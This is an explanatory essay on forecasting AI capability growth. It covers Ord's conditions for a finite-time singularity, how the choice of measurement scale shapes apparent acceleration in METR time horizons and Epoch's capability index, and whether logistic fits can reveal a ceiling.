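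A rising growth rate does not necessarily lead to a singularity. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, the level follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The level rises about 1,300-fold in a year but always remains finite. To predict a singularity from those three months, a forecaster would have to assume that the growth rate depends on the level as it does in hyperbolic growth.

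### The time for one round of improvement

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain in capability immediately helped research. In practice, developers have to finish a better system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord compares this with feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes time to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

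With steps, the growth equation becomes

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where n is the number of completed rounds. The level cannot become infinite after any finite number of rounds, however quickly f grows, because each round adds a finite amount to a finite level.

Suppose the gains on the hyperbolic curve arrive once a month, so that each month adds A²/12 to the level A. After 12 months, when the continuous curve is infinite, the level is only 6.9. It reaches 311 after 16 months, about 8,400 after 17, and 5.9 million after 18. The monthly steps remove the singularity, but they delay reaching a level of one million by only six months.

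In the eighteenth month of this example, the doubling time is about three days, although a round of improvement still takes a month. Ord therefore distinguishes the doubling time from the *generation time*, the length of one round. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero indicates superexponential growth, but a singularity also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

The result also holds when improvement is continuous rather than stepwise, provided there is a delay. Ord considers an equation in which today's rate of change depends on the level a fixed time ago. If the delay is one month, the rate of change over the coming month depends only on levels from the past month, which are finite. The level is therefore still finite at the end of the coming month, and the same reasoning applies to every month after it.

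Two processes with the same gain per generation can grow at very different speeds if their generations differ in length. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the example of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and neutron levels doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came from the delayed breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a multiplication of 1.0006, levels would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth is exponential in both cases because the generation time is constant, but it is over a thousand times faster in the second.

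Ord then lets the generation time vary from round to round, writing Tₙ for the length of round n. His "Singularity Theorem" gives two conditions, and the level becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when both hold:

- The total time T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher of motion.
- The level grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. This is the boundlessness condition.

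The level passes every finite value before a given date if infinitely many rounds fit before that date and their gains add up without limit. Both conditions are necessary. If only finitely many rounds fit, the level at that date is finite. If infinitely many fit but their gains add up to a finite total, the level has a ceiling.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a simple model of this kind in 1985. In it, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed makes these digital researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that such a singularity can occur even if speed grows only quadratically from one generation to the next, rather than exponentially, but not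 if it grows linearly. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) adds that Moravec considered the assumptions behind the singularity too optimistic.

If the rounds of a feedback loop shorten too slowly, there is no singularity, however large the gain per round. Ord illustrates this with two extreme feedback loops. In one, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies the level by 2^A, but there is no singularity because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to the level, yet there is a singularity because the rounds take about 100 years in total.

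These examples also show a weakness in the classification. Starting from 1, the loop without a singularity passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after four rounds, in just over two years. The loop with a singularity has reached about 3 by then, and only about 15 after a million rounds, which take more than 13 years. For any practical forecast, the loop without a singularity is far more explosive. Ord acknowledges that a classification based on behaviour at infinity may not apply in a world where every model fails at some finite level.

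### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and better methods for training a model from scratch take months. An AI can rewrite its *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work) in seconds. But scaffolding is a tiny part of what makes AI systems better, so Ord expects these rapid gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

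If the generation time has a minimum, long-run growth is linear when each round adds a fixed amount of capability and exponential when each round adds a fixed proportion. Ord finds the exponential outcome quite plausible. In his scenario, capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research, and the growth rate then climbs as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes a much faster exponential, which lasts until capability nears a ceiling and the path becomes an S-curve.

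Suppose every round doubles the level, the first takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. Without a minimum round length, infinitely many rounds take exactly ten years, so the level becomes infinite at that point. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that length after about 9.2 years and 24 doublings, when the level is 17 million times its starting value. The level then doubles every month, and at the ten-year mark it is 8.6 billion times its starting value.

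The practical effect of such a minimum depends on how low it is. With a minimum of six months, the rounds in this example would stop getting shorter after about 5.2 years, when the level had risen only 128-fold. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models from scratch and for later reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

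The theorem does not establish whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Wiblin (2026) summarises Ord's view in the introduction to an interview with him, writing that self-improvement probably will not cause one. But Ord warns that growth without a singularity could still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and the growth curve would keep the same shape.

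### What modellers mean by a singularity

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Modellers typically treat a singularity as a sign that their equation will stop holding before the singular date, because some factor they left out will become dominant. Physicists often treat singularities in their models the same way. The equation may still be useful until it fails, and because a hyperbola rises steeply, even a brief period of good fit can cover a very wide range of levels.

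Some measures can become infinite without anything impossible happening. A machine that stops making mistakes has an infinite average time between failures because its reliability has reached 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, and a system could have that but still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently from few examples.

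Writers also use "singularity" more loosely, for any large acceleration. According to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model*, the economist William Nordhaus's tests of the singularity hypothesis, published in 2015, did not distinguish growth that becomes infinite at a finite date from growth that becomes infinite only as time goes to infinity. Testing whether growth is getting faster cannot show which of the two is occurring.

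In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, found that a hyperbola fitted 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years almost perfectly. On their curve the population became infinite on 13 November 2026, the best-known singular date in forecasting. Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026?* (2026) gives the margin of error as about five and a half years. The three researchers reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population could grow faster instead of running short of resources. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

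IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s the curve was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections were. From about 1993, halfway to the singular date, population growth began to fall behind the curve, partly because birth rates were declining. For 2024, the fitted curve gave more than 60 billion people, while the actual population was about 8.2 billion. The margin of five and a half years covered only the uncertainty in estimating the date from past data, not the chance that population would stop following the hyperbola.

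## How the choice of scale changes the shape of progress

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their hyperbola to counts of people. Eight billion people are twice as many as four billion, so it makes sense to ask by what factor the population grew and whether that factor was rising. Nobody can count AI capability this way, so researchers have to construct a scale for it. Their choice of scale partly determines whether progress looks steady, explosive or nearly finished.

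### What a claim about growth requires

In the 1930s a committee of British scientists spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation, and never agreed. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) blamed the disagreement on the word "measurement", which covers several kinds of scale. He classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information in them.

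| Scale | Changes that preserve the information | Examples | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Ranking |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit, calendar dates | Comparing differences |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Kelvin, length, duration | Comparing ratios |

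An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, because zero on the Celsius scale does not mean an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit, the two temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a difference of 63%. In kelvins, they are 333 and 303, a difference of 10%. Of the three scales, only Kelvin starts at a true zero, so only the 10% describes how much hotter the object is. The ratio of two temperature differences is the same on all three scales, so warming from 20 °C to 30 °C is half as large a change as warming from 100 °C to 120 °C on any of them.

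Rates of change and acceleration compare differences, so they need an interval scale. A growth rate divides by the level, so it also needs a true zero. Suppose a score doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If the scale's designer had added 10 to every score, the series would be 11, 12, 14 and 18, and its growth rate would rise from 9% to 17% and 29%. If the designer had subtracted a half instead, the growth rate would fall from 200% to 133% and 114%. Moving the zero makes the same progress look superexponential, exponential or slower than exponential, but the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 in all three series. It is therefore meaningful to say that the gains double every year on an interval scale, but not that the level does.

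Durations form a ratio scale, so METR can properly report growth factors and use a logarithmic axis for its time horizons. But a ratio scale for duration need not be a ratio scale for the capability that time horizons are used to track. The length of the mercury in a thermometer has a true zero, but doubling that length does not mean the room is twice as hot. Similarly, a pupil who answers six questions out of ten correctly has 50% more right answers than one who answers four, but it would be odd to call the first pupil 50% better at mathematics.

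### One trend on three axes

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, has risen in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon curves steeply upward on a linear axis. Progress therefore looks steady on one chart and accelerating on the other, though both can show the same trend. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that relation holds, linear growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

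Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, so that the horizon doubles three times a year. With β set to 1 for simplicity, METR's success formula gives the system a chance of h/(h + 8) of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, where h is the horizon in hours.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Chance of success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 hour | 11% |
| 1 | 145 | 8 hours | 50% |
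| 2 | 160 | 64 hours | 89% |
| 3 | 175 | 512 hours | 98% |

The table's three columns describe the same systems. Each year, the index rises by the same amount and the horizon multiplies by eight. The chance of success was under 2% one year before the table begins, and it follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%.

The match between the two charts is more than a rough conversion, because their statistical models have the same form. For the ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

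score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If K = e^C and Q = e^D, the same equation becomes

score / (1 − score) = (K/Q)^α

METR's formula can be rearranged in the same way to give odds of success equal to (h/t)^β. The time horizon h corresponds to K, and its logarithm corresponds to C. METR publishes h, while Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of C. The equations with C and K fit any set of scores equally well, so benchmark results alone cannot show whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially.

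Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* thought that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it as linear than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because the index draws on more, and more varied, data. More data reduces the noise in each score but does not help in choosing between C and K.

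A critic of both charts argued in 2026 that neither has a good vertical axis. In the critic's view, treating even the ECI as an interval scale requires assuming that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same basic shape as capability rises. On a benchmark with α = 1, the formula counts the step from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and the step from 50% to 88% as two. If the shape may differ between benchmarks, someone can stretch the top of the scale, adjust the curves of the harder benchmarks to compensate, and fit the data equally well, so only the order of the models is certain. The critic suspects that a mismatch between older and newer tests contributed to the apparent acceleration of 2024, but expects that replacing the S-curve with another standard shape for all benchmarks would change the broad trend little.

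Physicists once had a similar problem measuring temperature. Mercury, alcohol and other thermometer fluids expand at different rates as they warm, and the rates are not proportional to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Ernst Mach's 1896 argument that it makes no sense to ask which fluid expands most evenly until someone has chosen a standard fluid, because "equal steps of temperature" has no meaning before then. Thermodynamics later provided a theory of temperature, and with it an absolute scale. No comparable theory of AI capability exists. The mismatch between AI scales is also much larger than the small differences between thermometer fluids, since progress looks linear on the ECI and exponential on the time horizon.

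### Why better systems do exponentially longer tasks

The critic's argument against treating the time horizon as a measure of capability starts with a much simpler measure, the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. The time horizon grows roughly exponentially with this share. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points in the share, so a 30-point increase corresponds to about five doublings, or a horizon about 32 times as long.

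The range of task lengths explains the 6-point figure. The tasks run from about one second to 30 hours (108,000 seconds), a range of 16.7 doublings. If they are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks, so a model whose horizon doubles gains roughly 6 points.

METR's exponential trend is not an artefact of this relation, because a different mix of task lengths would change the raw scores but not the length of task that each model completes half the time. The critic accepts that better models complete exponentially longer tasks, and explains that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

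Suppose a task of difficulty D takes a skilled person a time of c × e^(kD), with c and k constant, and the difficulty that AI systems can handle half the time rises by the same amount r every year. Starting from a difficulty of D₀, the time horizon after t years is

h(t) = c × e^(k(D₀ + rt)) = h(0) × e^(krt)

The horizon grows exponentially at rate kr even though the systems advance by equal steps of difficulty. The factor k, which turns this steady advance into exponential growth, describes people rather than AI.

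Studies of human test-takers give this idea some support. Completion times typically follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, and a difference in ability multiplies a person's times by a roughly constant factor. METR found something similar when it gave outside professionals maintenance tasks from its own codebase. Its engineers were about ten times as fast, though few people would conclude that they were ten times as capable.

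The critic then argues that if the time horizon were linear in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from 293 minutes to 719, would be a larger advance than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would also be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The result is much less strange on a logarithmic scale, where the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, a tenth of the roughly 13 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5.

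Leaving out METR's public tasks shrinks this step to about half of all earlier progress, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon hardly changes. At 80% reliability, the step is about 40% of all earlier progress. But the same odd comparison arises again a few months later with another pair of models, because a quantity that grows exponentially adds as much in each doubling time as in its entire previous history.

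If the time horizon overstates real ability by a constant factor, correcting for that does not change the shape of progress. Halving every horizon, or subtracting an hour from each, leaves the relative sizes of the steps the same. Making the recent steps look smaller relative to earlier ones requires a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one, on which capability no longer grows exponentially.

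This argument's weak point is its appeal to intuition. The psychologist Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that the intensity of a sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus, so equal multiples of loudness feel like equal steps. The critic concedes that users who feel that each new model is about as big an improvement as the last may be perceiving an exponential in the same way. But Fechner's law also depended on a choice of scale, because he had to assume that every just noticeable difference is an equal amount of sensation.

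### Hours as a natural unit

Someone who prefers to measure capability in hours rather than logarithms can reply that employers pay for labour by the hour. If a system can take over eight-hour tasks instead of four-hour ones, each success saves twice as many hours of wages. Capability in this sense means economic usefulness, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios.

The critic thinks this reply helps only a little, because the time horizon is a poor guide to usefulness. While horizons rose from roughly one hour to five over 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of working programmers went from finding that AI assistance slowed them by about 20% to finding that it sped them up by about 20%, though the later figure has many caveats. Tools that let AI systems write and run code on their own also changed the way many programmers work, without a corresponding bend in the time-horizon trend. The critic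 would rather measure money directly, because customers' willingness to pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth, even if it does not show how much more capable the model is.

Other evidence weakens the link between hours, value and difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and METR's researcher did not know why the correlation was missing. When METR estimated horizons in other fields, those for visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. On video-understanding tasks, the time humans took hardly predicted whether an AI would succeed.

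The reply is strongest as a claim about the wages saved on tasks that an AI completes, which double when the length of the task doubles. A company's total savings need not double, because it also pays people to check the AI's work and redo the failures, and because most of its work may not resemble METR's tasks.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's logarithmic axis has its own assumption, which is that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method makes the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. They replaced the line with a curve:

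log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, β is a slope shared by all systems, and t is the time the task takes a person. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and the only strong requirement on its shape is that it never falls. If METR's assumption were right everywhere, f would be a straight line.

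The plot of ability against time horizon was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a much smaller gain in ability than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits the data used to produce it better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. Keeping each family in one group ensured that no task's results were predicted from those of its near-copies. The curve predicted better than a straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. These measures were all *proper scoring rules*, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating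 honest probabilities.

They also built a second, more elaborate model that gives each task its own difficulty, so two half-hour tasks need not be equally hard. It also accounts for the tendency of an AI's repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. An AI's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would have been expected if the runs were independent, so ten runs on one task provide much less information than single runs on ten tasks. This model also beat the straight line on every measure.

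Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest recent systems, the curved and straight models nearly coincide. The finding changes how large the advances of the GPT-4 period look but hardly affects current horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that f could have further flat or steep stretches beyond the 30 hours that the tasks cover. If it does, the horizon could jump from a week to a month after a small gain in ability, or stall despite a large one.

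Their results also support the critic's view that the exponential comes from converting ability into human time. When they plotted each system's ability α, after choosing a suitable zero and unit, the points matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). The horizons from their own model matched less closely. METR's logarithmic chart is therefore very nearly a chart of ability as this kind of statistical model defines it, and that ability has risen roughly in a straight line. This does not establish that α is the true scale of capability, because α measures log-odds of success, and e^α would fit the same results equally well.

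### Percentage scores and their maximum

A dispute in March 2026 arose from reading growth rates off a scale that has a maximum. In *The Shape of the Thing*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick described AI progress as exponential and claimed that most graphs of AI ability have "that same curve" as METR's. He illustrated this with four tests scored in percentages: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of pencil puzzles, and OpenAI's GDPval, in which experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals.

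A blogger objected in *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026) that an exponential fitted to a percentage must soon pass 100%. A score of S% can double only log₂(100/S) more times, which is two doublings from 25%, one from 50% and a fifth of a doubling from 87%. The curve fitted to GDPval had reached 87% on 5 March and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. The blogger noted that the curve would have AI beating human experts 110% of the time by the summer. The curve for the pencil puzzles would reach 100% at about the same time as GDPval's, and the one for Humanity's Last Exam in early 2027.

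The exponential had already failed on GPQA Diamond. The chart's fitted curve reached 100% at the end of 2025 and abruptly went flat, and the latest eight models all scored below it. The exponential fitted the GDPval data closely, but many other rising curves would have too, because there were only five data points. The blogger proposed logistic curves for all four tests.

Mollick wrote that the tests showed few signs of slowing "at least until they reach the top possible score on the test", and in a post on X he said that he technically meant logistic improvement. The blogger replied that the distinction was important because a logistic curve implies that AI progress will slow and then plateau.

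The blogger is right about the scores but goes too far about AI. In the ECI's statistical model, if capability rises by one unit a year without limit, the score on a benchmark with α = 1 goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. These numbers lie on a logistic curve, yet capability never slows down. A logistic curve in the scores is what steady, unlimited progress would produce on any test with a fixed set of questions. It is also what a real slowdown might produce, so the shape of the scores cannot distinguish between the two. (Sigmoid curves fitted to time horizons are a separate matter, since hours have no built-in maximum.)

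Once a system scores near 100% on a test, the test can measure little further improvement. Two systems that both earn full marks may differ greatly on harder questions. A system that won every comparison on GDPval would have the highest possible score but could still get better at the work, just as chess programs kept improving after no human could beat them.

Restating the results on a different scale can remove the slowdown. Suppose a system's score rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. The gain in right answers shrinks from 5 points to 2.5. But the share of wrong answers halves each time, and the average number of questions per mistake doubles from 10 to 20 to 40. Which measure matters depends on the use. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent. For a system that proposes scientific discoveries, going from a 0% to a 1% success rate could matter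 more than all later gains.

Broken tasks lower the highest possible score on a benchmark, so if 2% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect system would score only 98%. METR notes that using such a benchmark to estimate the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would give zero for every model, however capable.

### What survives a change of scale

If capability lacks an agreed interval scale, a cautious forecaster can ask which claims would remain true on any scale that keeps the order. Let L(t) be the level on one scale and f any smooth, strictly increasing function, so that f(L) is the level on another scale. Differentiating f(L) twice gives its acceleration:

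d²f(L)/dt² = f′(L) × d²L/dt² + f″(L) × (dL/dt)²

The first term has the same sign as the original acceleration. The second depends on how the new scale curves relative to the old one, and it can outweigh the first. A series that accelerates on the old scale will therefore slow down on a new one that compresses high values enough.

The hyperbola 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year, is an extreme example. Replacing each level A with 1 − 1/A turns it into t, a straight line that reaches 1 after one year. The same change turns the exponential e^t into 1 − e^(−t), which keeps slowing down and never reaches 1. The new scale puts a ceiling on unlimited growth, although it ranks every level in the same order as the old one. A forecaster can turn any curve that always rises into a straight line by measuring each level by the date it was reached.

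In research on schoolchildren, the choice of scale can overturn conclusions. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, applied order-preserving changes of scale to reading scores from two large American surveys. Plausible changes reversed the growth of the gap between Black and white pupils from the start of kindergarten to third grade in one survey, and greatly reduced that growth in the other.

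| Claim | True on every order-preserving scale? |
|---|---|
| Model A scores higher than model B | Yes |
| A system first reached a given performance on a given date | Yes |
| Going from performance P to performance Q took 12 months | Yes |
| Progress is accelerating | No |
| The growth rate is constant | No |
| The latest step was larger than the one before | No |
| Capability has a ceiling | No |

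The durations in the third row are the same on any scale, but they don't show by themselves whether progress accelerated. If systems took 12 months to get from P to Q and 4 months to get from Q to R, progress accelerated only if the second step was more than a third as large as the first. Comparing the sizes of the two steps requires an interval scale. Durations are enough to compare two companies over the same stretch. If one took six months to get from P to Q and the other took three, the second was faster on any scale.

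Changing the scale of a measure doesn't change how two models rank on it, but switching to a different measure can reverse their order. For example, a model that leads on long programming tasks may trail on the broader mix of tests in the ECI.

METR originally forecast that AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, in 2030. The forecast gives a level of performance and a date, so anyone can check it without deciding how capability grows. But extrapolating to that date requires choosing a scale. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and eight hours a year from now. A straight line through those points reaches 64 hours two years from now on a logarithmic axis, but nine years from now on an ordinary axis.

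## S-curves, and whether data can show a ceiling in advance

Anyone who extends METR's trend in a straight line, on either axis, assumes that time horizons have no ceiling. Many growing quantities have one. An epidemic spreads almost exponentially at first, then slows as fewer people are left to infect, and the total number of cases traces an S-curve. If AI capability follows a similar path, a forecaster needs to know how high the ceiling is, but the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about that.

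### Logistic and Gompertz curves

The best-known S-curve is the logistic curve. Its rate of change is

dL/dt = k × L × (1 − L/K)

Here L is the level, K is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate the quantity would have without a ceiling. Dividing both sides by L gives the growth rate, k(1 − L/K). This is close to k while the level is low, falls to half of k at half the ceiling, and approaches zero as the level approaches K. Percentage growth therefore slows from the start, although at first too little to notice.

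The yearly gains, by contrast, grow until the level reaches half the ceiling, which is the inflection point, and then shrink. With a ceiling of 100, the level rises at a rate of 9k when it is at 10, 25k when it is at 50, and 9k again when it is at 90.

The Gompertz curve, named after a nineteenth-century actuary, has the equation

dL/dt = c × L × ln(K/L)

where c is a constant. Its growth rate, c × ln(K/L), falls by the same proportion every year. The halving path described earlier, which started at eightfold growth a year and levelled off at 20 times its starting value, is a Gompertz curve with c equal to ln 2.

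On a Gompertz curve, gains peak at the inflection point, where the level is K/e, or about 37% of the ceiling K. The ceiling is therefore about 2.7 times the level at the inflection point, compared with 2 times on a logistic curve. If a quantity were known for certain to have passed its inflection point at a level of 100, its ceiling would be 200 on a logistic curve and about 272 on a Gompertz curve.

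### Estimating a ceiling from early data

Suppose two logistic curves start at a level of 1 with the same k, and their ceilings are 100 and 1,000. When each reaches a level of 10, the first is growing at 0.90k and the second at 0.99k, so a tenfold difference in ceilings changes the growth rate by only about a tenth.

AI measurements are much too noisy to reveal a gap of that size. METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. If 131 days corresponded to k, the two curves would have doubling times of 145 and 132 days at a level of 10, both well within that interval. The interval is also based on almost three years of models, while an estimate of the growth rate at one point on a curve has to use a much shorter period.

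With k set to 1 a year, the levels develop as follows:

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 129 | 148 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 288 | 403 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 749 | 2,981 |

The two curves with ceilings take about 4.8 years to differ by a factor of two, which is the usual error on a METR horizon. By then the lower curve has reached 56 and passed its inflection point.

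Solving the growth-rate formula for the ceiling shows why estimates are so unstable:

K = L / (1 − g/k)

where g is the current growth rate. If the level is 10 and g is 95% of k, the ceiling is 200. If g is 90% of k, the ceiling is 100, and if g is 99% of k, it is 1,000. If g equals k, there is no ceiling at all.

METR gives this instability as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, warning that small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. Its other reason, that the logistic fits poorly because growth has not visibly slowed, is less convincing. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling is practically identical to an exponential over the period of the data, so its best fit cannot be worse by the same measure of error. The problem with the logistic is that many different ceilings fit almost equally well.

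### A fitted plateau in METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania concluded that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons and release dates of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, whereas METR's original paper had reported that it would be far in the future.

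The preprint also offers an explanation for a slowdown, in the form of a second model that splits capability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The *base* part covers gains from larger models, more and better data, and any later training that does not teach reasoning. The *reasoning* part covers gains from training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024. This part is zero for models without such training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes.

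Ge and colleagues fitted separate S-curves to base ability and reasoning. The estimated inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, four months after the preprint's date. In their account, base ability grew exponentially until scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. They expect progress to plateau once reasoning flattens too, unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

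They tried exponentials and splines in place of the two S-curves and compared all the fits by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between fitted and measured horizons. Taking the square root converts each error to minutes.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure tried to match | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 |
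| Base and reasoning, S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, splines | Success on individual tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

The single logistic has by far the smallest error. Among the three two-part models, the one with S-curves does best. Ge and colleagues took this as a sign that, within their model, S-shaped growth is more plausible than exponential growth.

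### What the error table can show

Measuring squared errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the latest models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes, so a curve that is 10% off for it misses by about 17 minutes and adds 299 to the sum of squares. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of two minutes instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 60 but adds only about 4. The single logistic is therefore mainly a fit to the five models with horizons of about an hour or more, all released within nine months of one another in 2025. METR uses errors in logarithms, which would count the 60-fold error as far larger than the 10% one.

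The table also compares the curves by squared error in minutes, though only the single logistic was fitted to minimise it. The last row shows the effect most clearly. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials becomes METR's plain exponential, so a version fitted to minimise squared error in minutes could have matched or beaten METR's score of 340. The model scored 2,875 because it was fitted to success on individual tasks instead, so its score is not evidence against exponential growth.

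The curves also differ in flexibility. METR's exponential has two adjustable constants, the single logistic has three, the two-part model with S-curves has six, and the version with splines has more than a dozen, while the data cover just 15 AI models. A fairer test would use data left out of the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian's test did and as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does.

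Ge and colleagues concede nearly all of this. They write that every error in the table is in-sample, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that the different fitting procedures make the comparison unfair. They also accept that multiplying the two parts together is an assumption that needs much more testing, and that two parts are too few to describe everything that has improved AI. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of it are, not to produce a rigorous forecast of their own. They suggest judging the rival curves by how well they predict later models.

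### The fitted ceiling against later models

The preprint does not state the ceiling of the single logistic, but its other figures allow an estimate. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is 6 June 2025. On METR's older suite of tasks, OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released five weeks after it, had a horizon of 109 minutes. Half the ceiling is therefore about 100 minutes, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes.

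The reported mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models gives a total squared error of 411, so the curve cannot miss any single model by more than √411, or about 20 minutes. Its height at the inflection point must then lie between 74 and 129 minutes, so the ceiling is at most about 260 minutes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that. It came out five days after the last model in the fit. On 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the preprint's date, METR published the model's horizon as 289 minutes on the older suite. METR's 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one result could not settle the matter.

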